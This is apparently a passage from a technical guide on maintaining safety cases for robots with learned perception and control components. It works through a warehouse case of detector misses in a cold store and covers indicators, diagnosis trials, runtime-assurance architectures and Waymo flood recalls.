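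*CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and counts successes and failures separately for each. The counts come from "safe probes", which are outputs recorded while the component has no influence on the robot, or while another safeguard limits the damage the component can do. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of fog is 80 per cent, a miss adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the failure count for clear weather.

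The researchers tested the method on an object detector and a public set of driving images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each row, so the last figure is 6/24, or 25 per cent. The formula that Herd and Heinemann used for their cone detector gives the last row an uncertainty of 2/24, or 0.083, against less than 0.0001 for all images together. The 25 per cent figure is rough because the row contains only 22 people, but it is enough to justify more tests in fog or a ban on driving in it.

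This is good evidence that an average can hide a weak spot, but weaker evidence that the method would work in the field. The images came with human labels for every person and for the weather, whereas a warehouse operator has to use a second sensor to find the people the detector missed. When the researchers deliberately labelled clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog became too optimistic. The method also never gives less weight to old data, so a detector that has recently got worse can keep a good score for some time.

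Splitting also leaves less evidence for each area. With no misses in 500 encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is still about 0.6 per cent, six times what C2 allows. At 500 encounters a month, the cold store would need six months without a miss to match E1. An indicator for a single area can therefore show within weeks that a claim is false there, but showing that it is true takes much longer.

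### False alarms and delay

The developer also has to decide how many misses in one area should count as a breach. Suppose the zone has 40 areas with 500 encounters each per month. The next table gives the number of false alarms per year if the miss rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 everywhere. It also gives the average wait for an alarm in an area as bad as the cold store, with 6 misses per 500 encounters. The wait assumes that the count does not restart at the end of the month.

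| Misses that trigger an alarm | False alarms per year, all areas | Average wait in the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | 3 working days |
| 2 | 43 | 7 working days |
| 3 | 7 | 10 working days |
| 4 | 0.8 | 13 working days |

If every miss raised an alarm, staff would soon learn to ignore alarms. A threshold of four misses produces less than one false alarm a year, but the robots would miss four people in the cold store before anyone had to act. A better detector would cause fewer false alarms at every threshold. For outcomes as serious as contact with a person, the threshold should be one, because investigating a false alarm does much less harm than overlooking a real one.

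### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failing policies

A monitor of the learned component might react before the fourth miss, or even before the first. Most recent work on such monitors concerns robot arms, so it is relevant to the picking policy in C3. Many of these arms run *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in as many as 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30 to 60 per cent of attempts at new ones.

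*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines two warning signs, an unfamiliar scene and a policy that is uncertain what to do. To detect unfamiliar scenes, the method trains one network to copy the output of another network with fixed random weights, using only scenes from successful runs. A large difference between the two outputs then indicates an unfamiliar scene. To measure uncertainty, the method has the policy propose many movements for the same scene. If the proposals form a few clear groups, such as grasping from the left or from the right, the policy has workable plans, but if they scatter, it probably doesn't.

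They tested five tasks, including folding a rope with a real arm, and set the thresholds using 10 to 50 successful runs per task. Averaged over all tasks, the choice of rule made a large difference:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signs, cautious threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
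| Both signs, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either sign, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last rule catches every failure early by flagging almost everything. Even the middle rule would be tiring to work with. If the warehouse arm failed in 5 per cent of picks, the middle rule would produce about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones in 1,000 picks, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

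A method called *conformal prediction* sets the cautious threshold and guarantees a limit on its false-alarm rate. In the simplest version, engineers record the highest warning score in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the fifth highest of these scores. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5 per cent of the time. The guarantee does not cover how many failures the detector catches, and it holds only if the new run resembles the earlier ones. Römer and colleagues aimed for false-alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent, but the cautious threshold flagged 16 per cent of successful runs in tests that included altered objects and positions.

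*SAFE* learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. A small network takes the policy's internal numbers as input and outputs a score for how likely the run is to fail. On simulated tasks that the detector had not trained on, the score ranked a failed run above a successful one about 78 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Two detectors of unfamiliar inputs did so 66 and 71 per cent of the time. *SAFE* also outperformed the alternatives on a real arm, in tests with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks.

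*SAFE* did worse in later tests under changed conditions. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) added clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. They scored detectors with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards caught failures and penalises false alarms. For one policy on a real arm, *SAFE* scored 0.41, while a rule that declares every run a failure scored 0.73. Training and calibrating *SAFE* on deliberately disturbed runs raised its score to 0.54, still below that rule. For another policy, the same training and calibration raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the rule's 0.77.

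*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sets a limit on missed failures as well as on false alarms. Someone must first label when each failed run went wrong, so that an alarm counts only if it comes in time. When conditions resembled the calibration data, both limits held every time the method certified a threshold, compared with 57 to 71 per cent of the time for earlier detectors. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40 to 86 per cent of cases, compared with at most 21 per cent for the earlier detectors. This is a clear improvement, but the guarantee is a weak basis for a safety claim because it may fail on new tasks, where the operator needs it most.

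These detectors are also unsuited to checking C3, which concerns the arm's reach. The limiter controls that reach whether or not the pick succeeds, so an alarm about a failed task, such as a dropped box, should not count as evidence that C3 is true or false. The alarm can still give engineers a reason to look at the images or, in some designs, switch the robot to a simpler controller. For C2, a detector of unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the cold store on its first day, but the developer would need to test such a detector in the warehouse before relying on it.

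### From measurements to a risk level

A breached indicator shows that a claim is in doubt, but not how much more dangerous the robot has become. Denney and Pai calculate the increase in risk by connecting measurements to a model of how an accident happens. In their runway example, the model starts with causes, such as a hidden centreline, and ends with the aircraft leaving the side of the runway. It also includes the safeguards between the two, each with an estimated probability of working.

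In Denney and Pai's aircraft taxiing example, one safeguard switches off the learned perception when it can no longer be trusted. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. They set an indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. After deployment, the operator lets the aircraft drift further before the switch-off, and the safeguard fails 4 times in 10. Pooling these results with the flight tests gives 30 successes in 42, which lowers the estimated reliability to 0.714. The failures also suggest that the centreline is hidden more often than expected, which raises the estimate for that cause from 0.05 to 0.067.

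With both changes, the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises from 16 to 24 per million operations. Denney and Pai divide the new figure by the old to get a *risk ratio* of 1.49. The broad risk category stays at "low", so an operator who looked only at categories would miss the increase. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the estimate rises to 240 per million, about 15 times the baseline, even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

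To guard against practical drift, the operator keeps counting failures by the original, stricter definition after relaxing the safeguard. Under the relaxed definition, some of the four failures might have counted as successes, and the rise in risk would have been harder to see.

The numbers are illustrative, and the samples are very small. A safeguard whose reliability stayed at 0.75 would still fail three or more times in about 47 per cent of batches of 10 operations, and the indicator would raise a false alarm each time. The baseline of 16 per million is also above the paper's example target of 1 per million for all taxiing. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably distrust calculated probabilities for such rare events, and suggest that a ratio is easier to defend than an absolute figure.

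In the warehouse, the whole fleet had 10 misses against 20 allowed, a ratio of 0.5, while the cold store had 6 misses against 0.5 allowed, a ratio of 12. If the scanner works as well in the cold store as elsewhere, the risk of hitting someone there is 12 times what the safety case allows.

### Checking the indicators themselves

The warehouse developer now has indicators for C2, but needs a reason to believe that they are sufficient. Ratiu and colleagues treat this as a claim like any other and draw a GSN argument for it. The top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. It rests on three smaller claims:

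- **Definition.** Lagging indicators capture every incident, loss and near miss. Leading ones give enough warning to act, and together they cover the important parts of the safety case. Staff update them when the system or its surroundings change.
- **Collection and analysis.** The fleet reports breaches reliably, and engineers look for the root cause of each one in time.
- **Response.** The operator can restrict the robots or service them more often, and the developer can correct the safety case, the indicators or the system itself. A larger fleet leaves less time to respond, because more robots are exposed to the same fault.

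The researchers then list 11 ways in which this argument could fail. For example, the surroundings may be too varied for any set of indicators, or a response may come too late. Since nobody can rule these out in advance, they propose *meta-indicators*, which monitor how well the indicators work.

One meta-indicator detects harm that occurs without warning. If a robot touches someone while M1, M2 and M3 all stay within their thresholds, the safety case needs another indicator. The cold store is a milder case, in which an indicator existed but covered too wide an area. Another meta-indicator detects a backlog, where an indicator is breached again before engineers have finished analysing the last breach. In the cold store, the detector misses someone every three or four working days, so if each review takes a week, the engineers fall further and further behind. Ratiu and colleagues recommend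 that the operator then take immediate precautions instead of waiting for the analysis. Other meta-indicators detect breaches whose cause nobody can find and breaches that continue after a repair or restriction.

The pattern is a useful checklist, but Ratiu and colleagues call it initial work and have not yet validated the meta-indicators. The pattern also includes no thresholds, so developers still have to decide how many unexplained breaches are too many, preferably before the first one occurs.

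## Diagnosing which claim an incident contradicts

M3 has logged six misses in the cold store, far too many to be chance, but the log doesn't show why they happened. The cause matters because failures that raise the same alarm can need very different responses (*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, 2026).

Many failure investigations end when engineers find the faulty component. To keep a safety case valid, they also have to work out which claim or assumption the failure contradicts. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) proposed using the safety case to guide the investigation, because existing methods could miss flaws in the safety argument.

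### Preserving and reconstructing the event

The operator first saves everything the robot might overwrite: camera images, scanner tracks, camera settings, and the fingerprint of the detector that was running. If someone updates the robots before these are saved, engineers may later test a different detector from the one running during the incident. Honest records also matter outside the engineering team. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) lists Cruise's disclosure of a 2023 incident, in which its car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, among the failures in that case.

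Engineers then build a timeline that separates what the sensors recorded from what people believe happened. Even the reported time can be wrong. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) studied faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, where staff often write the report after the truck has stopped, so the time on it can be several minutes late.

In all six cold-store timelines, the scanner tracks a worker within 4 m, the camera detector reports nobody, and the scanner stops the robot. Every robot was running detector 1.0. The misses involve five workers and four robots, so one unusual worker or one badly mounted camera can't explain them.

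### Separating rival explanations

A failure usually has several possible causes. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm that fails to grasp an object. The arm may have misjudged the object's position, never learned to correct itself, or received its sensor data too late. More training examples might fix the second problem but not the third.

The cold store differs from the other aisles in two ways. Its light is about 110 lux, compared with 300 elsewhere. This is still above the 100 lux in A1, so M1 raised no alarm. Its workers also wear dark hooded coats, which are not on the test list in A2. The monthly clothing check, M2, was not yet due when the store opened.

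The field data cannot separate these explanations, because everyone in the cold store wears a coat and works in the same light. If the light is the cause, A1 is true but E1 contains too few encounters near 100 lux to support the claim. If the coats are the cause, A2 is false.

The engineers therefore stage encounters that vary one condition at a time. A trained driver steers the robot, so nobody's safety depends on the detector. Twenty-five volunteers stand with their backs to the robot, as the workers did in the saved images, and those in coats keep their hoods up. The engineers run 250 encounters for each combination of conditions. At the cold store's miss rate of 1.2 per cent, 250 encounters would include at least one miss about 95 per cent of the time.

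| Light | Clothing | Misses in 250 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | Ordinary work clothes | 0 |
| 110 lux | Ordinary work clothes | 0 |
| 300 lux | Dark hooded coats | 11 |
| 110 lux | Dark hooded coats | 12 |

The coats cause the misses, even in good light. If clothing made no difference and the encounters were independent, the chance that all 11 misses at 300 lux involved coats would be about 1 in 2,300. The miss rate is higher than in normal work because the volunteers always had their hoods up and their backs turned.

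The trials do not show that C2 holds at 110 lux, because even with no misses in 250 encounters, the upper limit on the miss rate is about 1.2 per cent, twelve times what C2 allows. The engineers can reject dim light as the main cause of the six misses, but they should list the limited evidence near 100 lux as an unresolved doubt.

The fourth combination is necessary because light and clothing can interact. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) drove three cars towards a dummy at 25 mph, varying the dummy's clothing and the street lighting. Adding 20 lux of light raised the Mazda's average speed reduction from 30 to 84 per cent when the dummy wore black, but lowered it from 38 to 32 per cent when the dummy wore white. When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, neither the Mazda nor the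 Honda slowed at any light level. The Subaru avoided the dummy in every run but one. IIHS could not explain the problem with the strips, but road workers and their employers can still act on the result.

A light meter reading can also be a poor guide to the brightness of the images the detector receives. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, ran four learned policies on a small robot arm, first at 519 lux and then at 45. They succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts at 519 lux and 19 of 40 at 45. Both cameras were set to adjust their exposure automatically, and their images were only 3 and 19 per cent darker at the lower light level. The sample is too small to rule out a drop of 10 percentage points in the success rate. The result is still a good reason to compare the brightness of the saved images as well as the lux readings, and to leave the camera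 settings unchanged during the trials.

### Five possible results

A diagnosis can end in five ways, and each calls for a different action:

| Result | Warehouse example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Failure within the claimed rate | Outside the cold store, the detector missed 4 people in 19,500 encounters | Log the misses, keep counting and leave the claim as it is |
| False assumption | Workers wear coats that are not on the test list | Keep the robots out of those conditions, or gather evidence for them |
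| Wrong or outdated evidence | A test report combines results from two versions of the detector | Withdraw the report and repeat the test on the current version |
| Flaw in the argument | The argument assumes that the scanner catches everyone the camera misses, but both overlook a worker on a ladder | Correct the reasoning and find evidence for any new claim it needs |
| Hazard without a claim | A robot stops in front of a fire exit and blocks it | Analyse the hazard, write a claim, and restrict the robot until evidence supports the claim |

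Engineers should be most suspicious of the first result because it requires the least work from them. The cold-store misses were also within the claimed rate when the operator averaged them over the whole fleet. Engineers should check whether the failures share a place, a person or a condition before accepting this result.

It also matters whether the evidence is bad or the claim is false. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls the first *undercutting* a claim and the second *rebutting* it. If the test supporting C2 was run on an old version, C2 is undercut but may still be true. The six misses in 500 encounters rebut C2 in the cold store.

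The cold-store result contradicts assumption A2, so claim C2 fails there too. C1 needs a separate check, because dark cloth can reflect less laser light and M3 cannot log anyone the scanner misses. In the trials, the scanner tracked the volunteer in all 500 encounters in which the volunteer wore a coat, the floor was dry, and no load exceeded 50 kg, so C1 still holds. C3 also holds, because the limiter on the arm doesn't use the camera. Engineers can look for other claims that rely on A2 with the same change impact analysis they use for updates.

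*Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasoning behind each doubt, the assumptions in that reasoning, and how serious the doubt is. The entry for C2 therefore includes the trial results and the assumption that the volunteers stood and dressed like real workers. It also explains why the engineers rejected the light, so a reviewer can reopen the question. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, expect people to make the final judgement about the safety case, because that judgement requires understanding why each monitor exists.

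### What replay and simulation can establish

Before staging any trials, engineers can feed the saved images back into detector 1.0. If it again finds nobody, the network fails on those images, and they don't need a late message or a loose cable to explain the miss. They can also edit the images, for example by making the coat lighter, and see whether the detector then finds the worker. But they need a simulator to see what would have happened if the detector had worked, because the robot would have slowed down and its next images would have differed from the recorded ones.

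Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, automated this kind of search for self-driving cars and studied 144 accidents of 12 types. In one, a simulated car braked suddenly in a roundabout. Their method has four steps:

1. Replay the accident in a simulator.
2. Find the smallest change to the scene that prevents it. Here, removing a red truck was enough.
3. Compare the messages between the car's software modules with and without the change, and find the module whose output diverges first.
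4. Put the original scene back and search that module's settings for the smallest change that prevents the accident.

In this car, a neural network estimates the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red light to raise the estimate to about 0.2. When Feng and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.5, the car drove on.

This is good evidence that the truck triggered the braking and that the threshold allowed it. It does not show that 0.5 is a safe setting, because at that setting the car would ignore a real red light if the estimate were only 0.3. The method also searches only the settings, so it cannot be used to find out whether the network's training data had too few red trucks.

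A broken brake hose is a cause in a stronger sense than a hooded coat is, because engineers can see the break, replace the hose and predict that the brakes will work again. A detector that misses people in hooded coats has no broken part to replace. Its file is identical to the one that passed the tests, and the miss results from a huge number of values acting together. The trials show that hooded coats raise the miss rate, but not which values to correct or which other clothes will cause the same problem.

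In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) split the network's internal activity into separate features, link these to the robot's movement and surroundings, and then strengthen or weaken them to see how the robot's actions change. They report that this helps to explain failures. For C2, such a method might reveal a feature that responds to hoods, but engineers would still need trials to find out how often that feature leads to a miss.

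Simulation is especially unreliable for questions about light. Cowling notes that simulators darken the image directly, whereas a real camera may compensate for the dimmer light. One simulated benchmark that Cowling cites ranks lighting among the most damaging changes. In *RoboLab* (2026), by contrast, policies succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of simulated runs even when light intensity changed 500-fold, but they often failed if the wrist camera moved.

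### How often diagnosis succeeds

Seegers and colleagues tested automated diagnosis on 12 past truck incidents for which engineers already knew the repair. For each incident, several language-model agents analysed the same timeline using different methods, and each had to look for evidence against its own explanation. If the person who reported the fault had suggested a cause, only one agent saw the suggestion. The system then merged and ranked the explanations.

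In 10 of the 12 incidents, the system's top three explanations included a file that the repair had changed. A single agent with the same model and tools did this in 8, but with so few incidents the difference could be luck. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent.

The system was better at finding the right file or module than at explaining the fault. Two engineers judged its top three explanations against the known repair. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 incidents, the other in only 4. In three incidents, the system found the right file or module but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. The timelines were more dependable. Both engineers agreed that the timelines narrowed the search to the right area in 8 incidents, and neither found any timeline misleading.

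In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, drove onto the edge. It had briefly exceeded its speed limit, which switched off the search for dangerous terrain because that search worked only below a set speed. The reporter noticed the extra speed and blamed the speed control. An agent working alone followed this theory in all three of its explanations. In a system of several agents, one that hadn't seen the theory found the real fault, although the system ranked its explanation third. In another incident, only the agent that checked the reporter's theory found the explanation that both engineers rated highest. Investigators should therefore test a reporter's theory separately rather than adopt or discard it.

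These faults were in ordinary code, where a correct answer can be a file to repair. For the cold-store misses, the answer would be the detector's file, but the engineers already knew that.

### People as part of the system

Safety cases also rest on assumptions about people. If a remote operator can restart a robot after the scanner has stopped it, the safety case depends on the operator checking the camera images and seeing anyone in the way.

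This assumption can fail without a software change. If each robot needs help four times an hour, five robots generate 20 requests an hour and 50 generate 200. At 20 seconds per careful check, 200 requests would take 4,000 seconds, which is more than an hour. A single operator would have to rush or let the robots wait. The claim record should include a limit on the number of requests per operator, and the software should log how long the operator looks at the images before each restart. Staff can also hide a dummy at the edge of the picture and check whether the operator notices it.

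Bystanders are harder to manage because they may have had no training. A visitor may wrongly assume that the robot has detected them, and even workers may come to rely on it to give way. The developer can state a specific assumption about how people behave, such as that they rarely enter the robot's path less than 1.5 m ahead of it, and use the ceiling video to monitor whether it holds.

*An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Post, Woods and IJtsma, 2025) describes a way to find and record these assumptions. Assessors use two diagrams to judge how well the design helps people anticipate and control the system in different scenarios, and they document the conditions in which each assumption holds. They repeat the process during the system's life to update the safety case, and watch for signs that it needs revision sooner. In the warehouse, the process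 would be worth repeating when the number of robots goes from 5 to 50, or after a series of restarts that each followed only two seconds of checking.

### Common errors

A common error is to repair only the scene that failed. The developer could retrain the detector on the six sets of images until it finds all six workers, but that would be weak evidence that it can find workers in other coats, just as a robotaxi taught to stop for one school bus might not stop for the next. A single successful repeat can also be luck. Cowling accidentally ran one policy twice in similar light, with the object in the same ten positions. The policy succeeded seven times in each run, but the two runs had the same outcome in only six positions, about what chance would produce. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) takes a better approach by tracking how the remaining failures change after each repair.

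Another error is to stop at the first plausible cause. In the cold store, that would probably be the dim light, which anyone walking in would notice. The operator might install brighter lamps, see no misses for a week and close the investigation, while the coats continued to cause misses. Automated tools can make the same mistake if they choose from a fixed list of causes. *F4R* (2026), which diagnoses failures of robot arms, has labels for lighting, background and clutter, but none for clothing. That is reasonable for an arm that handles objects, but it would make a wrong diagnosis more likely in the cold store.

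Investigators may also blame a person whose role the safety case relied on. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, the software repeatedly misclassified her, emergency braking was off, and the safety driver wasn't paying attention. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and that US investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture. With emergency braking off, the driver's attention was an essential safeguard. Replacing the driver would not show that the next one could stay alert for a whole shift, so the developer needs evidence that drivers can do this, or a safeguard that works when they look away.

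## Restricting operation while a claim is in doubt

Suppose the trials that traced the cold-store misses to hooded coats took three weeks to plan and run. If the robots had kept working normally, the detector would have missed another four or five people in that time. The operator therefore restricts the robots on the day the engineers notice the cluster, when they know where the misses happen but not why.

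Acting on so little knowledge is reasonable because an unnecessary restriction only slows deliveries for a few weeks, while omitting a necessary one could lead to an injury. But an early restriction has to be broad. Until the engineers know the cause, it must cover everything the failures have in common, which here means the whole cold store. The engineers can narrow or widen it once the diagnosis is complete.

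### The logic of the cold-store cap

A restriction protects people if it makes the doubtful claim unnecessary or restores the assumption that failed.

C2 requires the robots to slow to 0.3 m/s within 4 m of a person. If the operator caps their speed at 0.3 m/s throughout the cold store, they meet that requirement there even when the camera misses someone. The cap works whether coats, dim light or something else causes the misses. Each robot's conventional speed controller enforces the cap using the map, not the camera.

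Restoring the assumption requires a diagnosis. The operator could make A2 true again by giving the cold-store workers coats from the test list, but only once the engineers know that the coats are the cause.

The speed cap has to start outside the door, because a worker may be standing in the doorway. E3 showed that a robot needs up to 1.5 seconds to slow from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s. If it slows evenly, it covers 1.35 m in that time. It must therefore start braking about 5.4 m from the doorway to reach 0.3 m/s by the time it is 4 m away.

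C1 is still necessary because the scanner has to stop the robot before it touches anyone. The speed cap makes this easier because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at a fifth of the speed it is 1/25 as long. Engineers still have to check C1's assumption that the floor is dry, since cold stores can have ice or condensation.

### Choosing a restriction

| Restriction | What speaks for it | Main weakness | In the cold store |
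|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the fleet | It requires no knowledge of the cause | All work stops, and halted robots can block people or traffic | Justified if the scanner had missed people too, because C1 would then be in doubt everywhere |
| Exclude a place or condition | The robots can work normally elsewhere | The cause may also exist outside the excluded area | Robots hand over goods at the door |
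| Lower the speed | The robot needs less distance to stop, and any contact is gentler | Work slows down, and some hazards don't depend on speed | Robots drive at 0.3 m/s |
| Add supervision | A person may catch failures that nobody has anticipated | It depends on the person's attention and reaction time | Someone walks beside each robot with a stop button |
| Return to an earlier version | It is quick if an update caused the fault | It brings back any faults the update had repaired | Impossible, because detector 1.0 is the first version |

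The operator chooses the speed cap because the robots can still fetch goods. A 30 m aisle takes 100 seconds instead of 20, which is tolerable in an area with few deliveries. Supervision at full speed would be weaker protection, because if the supervisor takes one second to react, the robot travels 1.5 m before it starts to brake. Supervision can also be remote. In a separate recall, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, allowed for more remote assistance when a car enters a freeway construction zone (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

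Returning to an earlier version helps only if the safety evidence for that version still applies in current conditions. In the warehouse, an older detector tested before anyone wore hooded coats might miss the same workers.

### Runtime assurance

The speed cap slows the robot even when the cold store is empty. *Runtime assurance* instead leaves the learned component in control until a monitor detects that the robot is approaching a limit, then switches to a simpler, verified controller.

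The best-known design is the *Simplex architecture*, introduced about 20 years before *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it. An *advanced controller*, which may be a neural network, runs the system in normal operation. A *baseline controller* performs a simple, safe action, and a *decision module* chooses between the two controllers. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. One such system, Auto GCAS, prevents aircraft from flying into the ground by taking over with a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021)).

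The hard part is deciding when to switch to the baseline controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies every safety constraint, and as *recoverable* if the baseline controller can also keep the system safe from then on. A robot moving toward a wall at full speed from 10 cm away is in an admissible state, because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one. The decision module has to switch before the robot leaves the recoverable states.

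For the warehouse robot, suppose the baseline controller brakes at *a* = 1 m/s². At speed *v* and distance *d* from an obstacle, the robot can stop in time if

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

At 1.5 m/s, the robot needs 1.125 m to stop. The decision module checks only every 0.1 seconds, so it needs a margin for changes between checks. The distance to the obstacle can shrink by 1.5 m each second, and if the robot is accelerating at 1 m/s², its braking distance can grow by 1.5 m each second. The spare distance can therefore fall by at most 3 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.3 m between checks, so the module switches when the obstacle is 1.125 + 0.3 = 1.425 m away.

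This guarantee assumes that the floor is dry, the obstacle is stationary, the checks run on time and the monitor detects the obstacle. On a wet floor that halves the robot's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², a robot that switches at 1.425 m would still hit the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the person covers 2.25 m while the robot brakes. The claim record should list each assumption with its own monitor.

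*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) uses a method that can account for moving obstacles. The software computes the set of positions the car could reach and does the same for other vehicles. If the car's set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set, the safety controller takes over.

C1 already works much like Simplex, with the scanner as the monitor and emergency braking as the baseline controller. A decision module that relied on the camera detector would be useless for C2, because it would miss the same people. The limiter in C3 is a *safety filter*, which checks individual commands and leaves the learned policy in control. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that filters can make a robot *chatter*, or switch rapidly between commands.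 They also note that Simplex can interrupt the learned controller too often, because it allows only states from which engineers have proved that the baseline controller can recover. They therefore give a mobile robot several baseline controllers and compute the safe region for its current situation. The robot stayed safe in their tests with injected faults.

Researchers also disagree about whether the baseline controller must be proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks during operation. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions. Developers can therefore use more capable baseline controllers, but they have to verify the checks instead.

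Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the original design never gives back control once it has taken over. Their design can return control to the neural network and retrain it during operation. Retraining in the field would be a problem for the assurance loop because it produces a version of the network that nobody has tested against the baseline.

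In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes a runtime assurance architecture as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are too complex for the usual process or were not developed to aerospace standards. The runtime assurance components (the monitor, the switch and the backup) must themselves meet design assurance requirements. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard's 2017 edition to learned components. According to the slides, such a component "may still contain surprises", but the architecture keeps these from affecting safety. The architecture can do this only for surprises the monitor can detect in time.

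### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The flood washed the car into Salado Creek (Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026)).

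According to the report, the defect is that the car "may slow but not stop" for a flooded lane on faster roads. In this event the car had detected the water, so the failure contradicts a claim about how the car responds, and a better flood detector alone would not have prevented it.

Waymo paused its San Antonio service that day. It also changed the weather rules and maps for all 3,791 affected vehicles to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. Its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. On 11 May, the final remedy was still in development, and the regulator asked Waymo to describe it in an amended report (NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026)).

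The restriction follows the same logic as the cold-store cap. If Waymo keeps its cars off flooded high-speed roads, they don't need to stop for floodwater there. The restriction works only if Waymo can predict where and when roads will flood.

### How restrictions fail

That prediction failed within a month because the restriction depended on weather alerts. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports that an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's own triggers took effect. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that floods had also held up "a handful" of other cars (*Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026).

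The cold-store cap has a similar gap. The workers' hooded coats cause the misses, and the cap doesn't cover workers who wear them into the main aisles, where robots still drive at 1.5 m/s. Once the engineers know this, the operator has to make workers leave the coats at the cold-store door or extend the cap to every aisle those workers use.

A robot may also be unable to tell that it has entered the conditions its restriction excludes. In WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech says that Waymo's cars can struggle to judge the depth of a puddle. This makes a rule against entering deep water hard to enforce. In the warehouse, a robot that misjudges its position by a few metres could enter the cold store at full speed. A magnetic strip in the floor outside the door would give it a second signal to slow down.

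A stricter rule, such as stopping for any standing water, can create another hazard. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that during a storm in San Francisco on 18 November 2026, one Waymo car blocked traffic at a flooded intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded street. The mayor counted at least five stranded cars. A passenger in one of them waited half an hour before remote staff moved the car out of the way (Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026)). Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm but didn't pause the service until about 11 a.m.

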